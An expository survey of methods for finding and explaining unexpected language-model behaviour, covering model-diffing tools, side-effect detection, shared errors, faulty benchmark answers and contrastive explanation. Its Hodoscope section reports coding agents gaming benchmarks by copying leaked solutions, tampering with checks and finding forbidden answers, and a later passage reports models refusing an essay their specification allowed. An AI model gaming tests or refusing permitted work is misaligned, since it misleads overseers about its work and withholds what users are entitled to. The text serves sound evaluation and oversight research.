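An agent may take many actions during one run of a task, such as opening a file or starting a program. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) introduce a tool that finds actions common in one set of runs and rare in others. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up the answer to a test problem, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised that this was a problem only after they described the shortcut. A model used to review agents' actions may therefore miss a behaviour that nobody has told it to look for.

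Hodoscope works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, covering what the agent did and why. It leaves out names specific to the project, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
2. A program embeds the summaries and uses the embeddings to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each set of runs, the program estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map.
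4. From that density, it subtracts the average density of the other sets.
5. A person examines actions from the regions with the largest differences and decides whether anything is wrong.

With *K* sets of runs, the difference for set *g* at point *p* on the map is

Δ*g*(*p*) = *f*g(*p*) − [sum of *f*h(*p*) over every other set *h*] ÷ (*K* − 1)

where *f* is the estimated density. If the density at some point is 0.30 for one model's runs and 0.04 and 0.02 for two others, the difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The tool can also suggest an order for the review. It starts with the most distinctive action and then favours actions that are both distinctive and far from those already chosen, which spares the reviewer a series of near-copies.

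Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three programming tests with 63,703 actions in total. They measured how many actions a reviewer would examine before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

| Test | Runs under review | Runs for comparison | Cheating actions in the reviewed runs | First case with Hodoscope | Without comparing sets | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 (940 actions) | 14 other models (17,563) | 17.3% | 1st | 1st | 6th |
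| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks (26,375) | GPT-5 on the original tasks (6,966) | 1.1% | 4th | 62nd | 91st |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 (4,006) | 4 other models (7,853) | 3.3% | 3rd | 4th | 29th |

The tool reduced the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench, compared with reviewing them in random order.

On Commit0, the researchers discovered that agents had been copying existing solutions that the test had accidentally left within their reach. After the test's maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. The other two tests had problems that were already known, which the researchers used to check the tool. On ImpossibleBench, agents tampered with the checks on their work, and on SWE-bench, an agent found answers it shouldn't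 have had.

Comparing sets of runs accounts for only part of the saving. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, a version that instead favoured the densest regions of the reviewed runs did as well or nearly as well. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest.

The counts also leave out the work of finding the right set of runs. On Commit0, a reviewer who did not already know where to look might have had to check 15 models. The counts also apply only to a reviewer who recognises cheating on sight. The researchers needed less than ten minutes for each discovery, but they had built the tool. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

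### Fine-grained differences in predicting text

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models word by word. Slice discovery by error needs correct answers, but this method can use any existing text because the actual next word serves as the answer. For each word, it joins an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each item as a combination of a few learned features, to find patterns. The paper used 3,000 features and up to 50 of the most typical words for each.

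The researchers kept a feature only if the models' probabilities typically differed by more than 10 percentage points or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described what the words had in common, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. The researchers corrected some descriptions and discarded features with no clear theme.

They applied the method to about 80 million words of websites, books, code and other text. Perplexity, the usual overall measure of how well a model predicts text, is lower when the predictions are better. Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two open models with seven billion parameters each, had almost equal perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80. Yet comparing these two families produced more distinct features than comparing different sizes or versions before and after chat training. The chat version of Llama 2 had a much worse perplexity (13.91) than the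 original, but predicted words better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them.

Many of the features concern punctuation and spacing, which few users have expectations about, but they do give some indication of what the models write. Tjuatja and Neubig picked eight words or symbols and predicted which of two larger models would use each more often in its own text. Six of the predictions held up in a statistical test, one was inconclusive, and one word never appeared in the sample.

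### Side effects of changing a model

Developers who change a model usually check whether the change had its intended effect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for everything else that changed:

1. They sort prompts into topics and collect replies from the model before and after the change.
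2. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ.
3. Another language model reads the hypothesis and new replies, without knowing which version wrote them. It scores each reply from 0 to 100 according to which version the hypothesis suggests.
4. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the versions better than chance, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.

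Without the correction, a tester who checked 135 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level would see about seven pass by luck. Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to an average of 5% of the hypotheses that pass.

They first gave a model secret instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, and repeated the search four times for each. Every search found the persona in at least one topic unrelated to it, and on average 65% of such topics revealed it. But an instruction to play a role affects nearly every reply, so this was a fairly easy test. They then studied three real changes. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

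| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Openings to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reasoning model's output | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing ten facts had the strangest effects. The edited model often strayed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits were about such places. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. The model with its knowledge of Harry Potter removed completed sentences about other subjects slightly less fully and accurately.

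A hypothesis can pass without being right in every detail, because it may combine several differences and only one of them has to help identify the version. The results also depend on the prompts. For example, someone who had used only the personality statements would have found no side effects of removing Harry Potter.

Because the method looks at typical replies, it can miss rare behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes exaggerating the change instead. At each step, the program takes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens and computes

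amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

These scores are logarithmic, so if training made one token ten times as likely relative to another, setting α to 1 multiplies its relative likelihood by a further ten, and setting α to 2 multiplies it by a further hundred. A tester can then see behaviour that training made only slightly more common in a small number of samples. People don't use the amplified model, so the tester still has to measure how often the real model behaves this way.

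### Differences that may not matter

A real difference between models can be a harmless matter of style. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 prompts from real users. Most of the differences they found were in format and tone. The share of replies with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview of a newer one, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google hadn't documented these changes. Most readers would hardly mind them, but they could matter to a programmer whose software is built to handle plain text.

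Kempf and colleagues suggest rating each reported difference on how often it appears, how reliably it identifies the right model, how interesting it is and whether its description is too narrow or too broad. Frequency alone is a poor guide because a rare difference can still be reliable. One model they tested, which was trained on examples of risky financial advice, gave noticeably more harmful advice on only 3.4% of new prompts, but every such case identified the right model. Language models rated how interesting the differences were, so those ratings don't show what surprised people.

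The comparison also missed a difference the researchers knew about. They used a model that another team had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of their two methods detected this assumption, because few of the prompts could elicit it.

Agents can also differ harmlessly, for example by using different methods to find bugs, so Hodoscope relies on a person to judge whether a difference is harmful. Someone who has read the developer's notes may expect even a harmful difference. A tester still has to find out what people expected before calling a difference an edge case.

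### Failures that models share

If two models make the same mistake, comparing them reveals nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens when two models judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

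where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With unrelated errors, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%, so disagreement exposes only 56% of either model's errors. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers the shared errors to 7.2%, while halving both error rates lowers them to 3.7%.

Choosing models from different developers therefore helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

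The problem remains even with more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

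Adding more models helps to some extent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that at least one of 67 models was right on nearly every multiple-choice question, but that all 67 failed certain open-ended problems in mathematics and programming. Part of this difference is probably luck, since some of the 67 models will guess the right option. Even when every model fails an open-ended problem, comparing their answers can still reveal the failure if the wrong answers differ.

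Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to catch some errors that two models share, without knowing the correct answers. A tester asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they agree with each other, but the contradiction shows that they share an error. If both say that 61 is larger and not smaller, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

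Comparing models can miss unexpected successes in the same way. If two models both identify crop diseases far better than people expect, comparing them won't reveal this.

Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although OpenAI's specification required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement between the models would have missed this refusal because they all responded the same way. The researchers found it only by also checking the replies against the specification.

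## Deciding whether the person, the test or the model is wrong

Many apparent departures come from faults in the test rather than the model. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent errors by language models on six physics tests. The question or its reference answer was faulty in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in the remaining 19.

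That 6% share is probably lower than in most tests, because for four of the six tests the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. A strong model is more likely to fail every attempt at a faulty question than at a sound one.

A practitioner can check the possible causes in the following order. The test comes first, because repeating a faulty test only repeats the fault.

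1. The marking is wrong. Read the response to see whether it is a correct answer in another form.
2. The reference answer is wrong. Ask someone to solve the question without seeing either answer.
3. The input is ambiguous. Look for a sensible reading under which the response is right.
4. The result is due to chance. Draw new samples or, for a slice, test new inputs.
5. The expectation is mistaken. Look for evidence about the expectation that doesn't come from the model.
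6. The departure is a real property of the model. This is the remaining explanation if the other checks find nothing.

If a test's reference answer is wrong, there was usually no edge case. An input that surprised somebody because their expectation was mistaken is still an edge case, as when Claude surprised Knuth, but the person's belief needs correcting rather than the model.

### Wrong marks and wrong reference answers

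Marking errors are often easy to spot. In one question, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, and each ball has weight *P*. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in the rope as *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. Both equal about 0.136*P*, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit.

| Test | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Model wrong |
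|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |

Nearly all the known marking errors come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. A judge model with a poor rubric can make similar mistakes, so the WeirdChat researchers revised their rubrics against a person's labels.

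Wrong reference answers are an old problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. A program flagged examples where a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and five online workers checked each flagged example, or each of a random sample in the two largest sets. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the model's confidence alone was poor evidence against a label. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the figure was nearly 6%. For language models, *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors.

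Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong on all 30. A model that is right 80% of the time fails about 194 of the 970 sound questions, so the 30 faulty ones make up about 13% of its apparent failures. A model that is right 98% of the time fails only about 19 sound questions, so the faulty ones make up about 60%.

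*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The problems and solutions came from experts, who would typically need up to a day to solve a problem in their own field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every one of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

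Rechecking only the disagreements misses any error that the expert and the model both make. Shared errors are unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number, as in many of these problems, but more likely on multiple-choice questions, where models often choose the same wrong option. *Jais 3* describes a wider check, in which reviewers examine every question that at least one of several strong models gets wrong. A tester can also recheck a random sample of the answers that agree with the reference.

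#### When stronger models disagree more

If many models have answered the same questions, their answers can show which reference answers to check first. On a hard question with a correct reference answer, agreement with it rises as models get stronger. If the reference answer is wrong, agreement tends to fall. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe both patterns with one formula:

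chance of agreeing with the reference = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply agreement changes with ability. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so when *a* is positive, *c* is the level of agreement for very weak models and *d* is the level for very strong ones. The program fits the formula to each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flags the question if *d* = 0 fits better.

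Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and seven tests. Of the 200 most suspicious reference answers, 95% were wrong. One, about business etiquette, included the claim that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference worked nearly as well, at 91.5%.

However, GPT-5.4 flagged reference answers as wrong based on the judgements of several strong models. If those models share a misconception, this method would flag a correct reference answer as wrong. The flags are best used to choose which questions a person should check.

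### Inputs with more than one reading

Correcting a reference answer doesn't help if the question has several defensible answers. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the workers' check, only 1,428 had a clear replacement. For 597 photographs, most workers said that both the original label and the program's suggestion applied, and for 293 most said that neither did. There was no majority on the other 598.

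Experts can write ambiguous questions too. In one CritPt problem, the solver must find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting particles but isn't told which of two conventions to use for their spins, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues repaired the question by writing out the formula. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems with unclear conventions and changed the marking to accept the conventions the models had used.

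A useful check is to clarify the question and ask it again. If the model now gives the expected answer, the original wording probably caused the unexpected one, unless the added words also made the task easier. If the model still gives an unexpected answer, ambiguity is a less likely explanation.

Some questions have no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes medical calculations that are impossible with the information given, and proposes changing the reference answer to "N/A". A model that declines to calculate a score would then be right. In tests of AI agents, the test setup may be at fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists incorrect numerical tolerances and file paths that don't exist where the agent runs.

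When people disagree about an answer, some may have made a mistake, or the input may allow several answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) separates the two by asking annotators to explain their labels and later to judge whether the explanations are valid. If an annotator no longer accepts their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If explanations for two different labels are both judged valid, the input is ambiguous. Mistakes may be the less common cause. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

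The number of errors found also depends on the choice of judge and on how many judges must agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 labels in a similar dataset to be wrong. At least two of three judge models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38, about a fifth of Gemini's count.

A model can depart from what people expect even when the input is ambiguous. If people expect a chatbot to ask which date "5/6" means, picking either date without asking departs from that expectation.

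### Repeating a single case

If a model shows a behaviour with probability *p* in each sample, and the samples are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of samples a tester needs:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
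|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, if the behaviour doesn't appear in *n* samples, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 300 samples, that limit is about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule is less accurate for small samples. For ten samples it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

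Suppose a model answers an English question in Russian, and the tester then repeats the question 30 times and gets only English replies. The model's rate of answering in Russian could still be nearly 10%. The model did give the first reply, so the tester still has to work out how often this happens and whether that differs from what people expected. One correctly marked case contradicts an expectation that it never happens, but is unsurprising if people expected one error in twenty. The tester should estimate the rate from the new replies alone, as WeirdChat does.

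Even strong models give many inconsistent answers. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts and solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts. It failed the other 8.6% every time, which accounts for 8.6 of the 21.3 percentage points it lost. The remaining 12.7 points, about 60% of its failures, came from questions it also answered correctly at least once.

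Results from a single run can also mislead because errors are not always independent. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, solved 21 problems with the web and 26 without it. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems, in which the run with web access made a sign error early and carried it through the rest. The five-problem difference is therefore closer to one error than to five independent ones, which makes it weak evidence that searching made the model worse.

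### Testing many slices at once

A search for failing slices may examine hundreds of candidates, and some will look bad by chance. Suppose a tester checks 200 slices on which the model is no worse than usual, using a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate. About ten will appear to be failing. If another 20 slices have a real problem and the test detects 16 of them, the tester has 26 findings, of which ten (38%) are false.

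The strictest common remedy divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 220 slices, a slice counts as a problem only if its p-value is below 0.05/220, or about 0.0002. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the slice is harmless. This remedy keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses many real problems.

A less strict remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used for this, works as follows:

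1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and accept the first *k* findings.

Suppose five of ten slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure accepts four slices. Five would pass without correction, and only two would pass under the strictest remedy. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and tests on overlapping slices may not meet that assumption.

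Neither correction is enough if a program built the slices by looking at the errors. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate everywhere, and a program compares 200 slices of 50 photographs each. The average slice will contain 2.5 errors, but the worst will typically contain seven or eight, which makes its error rate appear to be about 15%. A p-value calculated from the same photographs would mostly reflect how extensively the program had searched.

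The tester should therefore write down the slice's description and then test the slice on fresh data. With 100 new photographs, ten or more errors would be a reasonable threshold. A harmless slice reaches that threshold about 3% of the time, while a slice with a true error rate of 15% reaches it about 94% of the time. If the tester checks 20 slices this way, they need to correct for 20 tests.

But fresh data doesn't protect against faulty references. If the same annotators misunderstood the same category when they labelled the new photographs, the false slice will appear again.

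### Testing the expectation itself

If the test is sound and the result holds up, the person may have been wrong about what the model should do. In the interviews by Hong and colleagues, the head of machine learning at an internet company described a way of testing such beliefs. Her team writes them as shape constraints. For example, "A higher grade never hurts an applicant" becomes

*f*(*x*, *z* + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every δ > 0

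where *z* is the grade, *x* is everything else about the applicant and *f* is the model's score. The team trains the model to obey the constraint and checks whether its accuracy falls. If accuracy falls a lot, she said, "you have to ask, what's going on in there". She added that she lacked good tools for finding out.

In one example, from *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained models on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, an admission test. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a higher chance of passing than those with 3.5. The researchers then trained a different, simpler type of model with and without the constraint that raising either input could never lower the predicted chance of passing. Its test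 accuracy was 94.97% with the constraint and 94.89% without it.

Penalising higher grades therefore gave that simpler model no visible advantage, and the pattern may have come from sparse data. But the result doesn't prove that higher grades always help. If the model breaks the rule for only 1% of applicants, correcting all of those predictions can change overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. A tester who cares about those applicants should measure accuracy on them separately.

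A small test set can also hide a mistaken expectation. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) imposed shape constraints on models that predict loan defaults and bankruptcies, using five datasets and three software libraries. The relative loss in AUC ranged from about zero to 2.9%. AUC here is the chance that a model rates a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who doesn't. On the smallest dataset, with 300 test cases, the estimated loss with one library was 1.1%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%. On a dataset of that size, a tester could impose a false belief and see no clear fall in AUC.

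When accuracy does fall, the data contain a pattern that conflicts with the expectation. The belief may then be a "superstition", as one of Hong and colleagues' interviewees called such mistakes. But there are other explanations:

- The data may be biased. If past recruiters marked down older applicants, a model that rewards long experience will match their decisions less well, although the expectation is reasonable.
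- An input may stand in for something the model can't see. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. If its students are unusually good, a 2.7 really does predict success better than a slightly higher grade from elsewhere.
- Several constraints may be acting together. Koklev's largest losses were on Polish company data, with constraints on 41 of 64 inputs. The total doesn't reveal which of the 41 beliefs is wrong, so a tester would have to remove them one at a time.

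The university example also involves two beliefs that are easy to confuse. "Students with higher grades are more likely to pass" is a factual claim that data can refute, while "a model should not penalise an applicant for higher grades" is a judgement about fairness, which someone can reasonably keep even if it makes the model less accurate.

The method requires that the tester can retrain the model and that the belief fits a simple rule, so it rarely suits someone testing a finished chatbot. For a factual question, the tester can look for independent evidence instead. For example, working through the situation shows that soup on the table gets colder even when Ali turns on the stove, so a model that answers "colder" is right, although most people expect the soup to get warmer.

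### Errors that remain

Some failures remain after every check. After correcting the physics tests, Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. One question asked for the sum of three factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128. On another question, about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could land at different times.

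Four attempts are enough to show that these errors are not rare accidents, but too few to measure their rates precisely. A model that fails all four times could still have a true failure rate as low as about 47%, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/*n* rule. A tester who wants to use such a question as a reference point should draw more samples and save the exact prompt, the expectation and the model version with the results.

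## Explaining a departure from what was expected

Once a tester has ruled out faults in the test and bad luck, the remaining task is to find out why the model behaved as it did. Hong and colleagues proposed edge cases as reference points for this work. Research on how people explain things supports the proposal, through an argument with three premises:

1. People ask why something happened mainly when it was abnormal or unexpected.
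2. A why-question compares what happened with an alternative that didn't happen.
3. After a surprise, the alternative is whatever the person expected.

If these are all true, the tester can use a recorded expectation to decide which question to answer. The answer is a contrastive explanation of why the model behaved as it did rather than as people expected.

### Facts, foils and abnormal conditions

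The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, illustrates why the foil matters with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a poor answer if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) gives the example of asking why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. The answer might be that it had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945.

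The lifeboat prompt raises two such questions: why the model used Russian rather than English, the language of the prompt, and why it switched to Russian in particular rather than, say, Chinese. The two may have quite different answers.

Lipton argued that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than plain ones. Miller gives the example of a program that identifies beetles, spiders, bees and flies in pictures. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs. Without a foil such as "spider", a full explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and missing stinger. Lipton added that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories, because otherwise there are too many differences to choose from.

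Of the remaining differences, people tend to pick the unusual one. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people look for an "abnormal condition", something that is present in the case to be explained and absent from the contrast case. A house fire needs oxygen, but people blame the dropped cigarette, because houses that don't burn contain oxygen too. Psychologists had long studied three kinds of information that people use when they explain somebody's behaviour, and Hilton and Slugoski argued that each kind works by supplying a contrast case. All three have counterparts for AI models:

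- Consensus is whether other people react in the same way. A tester can check whether other models give the same response.
- Distinctiveness is whether the person reacts differently to other things. A tester can try the model on other inputs.
- Consistency is whether the person reacts in the same way on other occasions. A tester can draw more samples.

In two experiments, Hilton and Slugoski found that people's knowledge of the world affected how informative these comparisons were to them, which in turn predicted the causes they named. Later experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* also supported this account. People who know different things about an AI model may therefore need different explanations of the same output. For someone who knows that a model often switches languages, a switch is normal, and only the choice of Russian may need explaining.

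### Testing the argument

There is fairly good evidence that surprise prompts people to ask for explanations. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill showed people scenarios with a program that classifies texts and asked what explanation they would like. When the output matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites earlier research in which users were more likely to ask for contrastive explanations when an application's behaviour seemed inappropriate.

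But people also ask for explanations out of curiosity, and they may not ask for one when a model gives the expected answer for a bad reason, as the skin lesion model in the trial by Boggust and colleagues may have done.

Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Miller says research indicates that people request only contrastive explanations, but he also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions simply ask how a fact came about. They say people typically ask such questions out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. The argument for edge cases requires only that people ask contrastive questions about unexpected events, so this objection doesn't undermine it.

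Knowing the foil is not enough to produce a satisfying explanation. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, showed 181 participants the outputs of a text classifier with one of two kinds of explanation. A factual explanation said why the classifier had chosen an output, and a counterfactual one said why it had chosen that output instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would serve people best for expected outputs and counterfactual explanations for unexpected ones. The results confirmed the first half. For unexpected outputs, neither kind seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what people needed.

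In the later study, participants also disagreed about what they wanted after an unexpected output. Those who chose from a list were divided, while those who answered in their own words slightly favoured a "mechanistic" explanation, an account of how the system's internal workings produced the output. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) suggests that people may first want to learn how a system works and find counterfactuals useful only once they know the basics. A surprise can also make people doubt their whole picture of the system, and explaining one output would not restore it. Both studies used text classifiers, so people might want something else from a chatbot.

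#### Does the foil have to be what people expected?

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared different foils directly. The 628 participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. They did five tasks alone, 14 with one of several kinds of help, and then five more alone. The AI's advice was right about 71% of the time. The researchers trained a separate model to predict what people would choose, using the choices of people who had worked without help.

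| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The AI's choice, with reasons for it | 39% |
| The AI's choice compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| The AI's choice compared with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| The AI's choice compared with the answer people would probably give | 47% |

The scores are adjusted for how well participants did at the start. Participants learned significantly more from a comparison with the predicted answer than from reasons alone, but the advantage over a comparison with a random alternative was only marginally significant. Those who saw a comparison with their own answer did not do significantly better than those who saw only reasons, even though their own answer was certain to be the alternative they had in mind. They received the explanation after committing to that answer, which may have affected the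 result.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for explaining by contrast than for using people's expectations as the foil. It measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not how well they understood why an AI system did something odd.

### Explaining one case

A foil is a different output. A counterfactual explanation of a model's behaviour describes a different input that would have produced it, such as "if your income had been $40,000 rather than $30,000, the bank would have approved the loan". Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, a visual tool for exploring such explanations, describe the usual way to find one. Given a model *f*, an input *x* and a wanted output *y*′, a program looks for the input *c* that minimises

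λ × (*f*(*c*) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *c*)

The first part is large when *c* doesn't produce the wanted output *y*′, and *d* measures how far *c* is from the original input. The program raises λ until the output for *c* is close enough to *y*′. To explain an edge case, the tester sets *y*′ to the output that people expected.

The result depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose that either an extra $10,000 of income or an extra 100 points of credit score would have secured the loan. If incomes in the data span $200,000 and credit scores span 550 points, the income change covers 5% of its range and the credit change 18%, so the program would report the income change. But the applicant might find it easier to raise their credit score. DECE therefore offers several counterfactuals and lets users fix some features or limit how much they can change. It also restricts each counterfactual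 to a few changed features, because a list of twenty small changes would explain little.

Text has no such simple measure of distance, but a tester can follow the same approach by hand. In an invented example, someone writes to a chatbot: "Please suggest three birds to look for by the river. Best wishes, Ingrid". People expect a reply in English, but 20 of 50 sampled replies are in Norwegian. The tester changes one part of the message at a time and samples 50 new replies for each version.

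| Version of the message | Replies in Norwegian |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 50 |
| "Trees" instead of "birds" | 22 of 50 |
| Without "Best wishes" | 18 of 50 |
| "Emma" instead of "Ingrid" | 0 of 50 |

The model behaves as expected when the message is signed "Emma" instead of "Ingrid". This message is the nearest ordinary case, and it meets Lipton's requirement because it differs from the original by one word. But the two names differ in several ways. Ingrid is typical of Scandinavia and less common in English, and the model may have learned something peculiar about that name in particular.

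New messages can separate these possibilities. Suppose requests signed "Solveig" draw Norwegian replies about as often as those signed "Ingrid", and requests signed "Agnieszka" often draw Polish ones. Suppose also that requests signed with a rare English name get English replies, as do requests that mention a friend called Ingrid but are signed "Emma". The best explanation is now that the model sometimes treats the sender's name as a sign of the language they want. The tester can then measure how often this happens on a specific slice of inputs, English messages signed with a name typical of another language.

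Changing one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to cause the behaviour. If the message had also mentioned a Norwegian fjord, and that alone could trigger a Norwegian reply, the model would still sometimes have replied in Norwegian after the tester changed only the name. The tester might then have ruled out the name too early. Testers can avoid this mistake by changing suspected causes together as well as separately.

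#### Why scores for each feature can mislead

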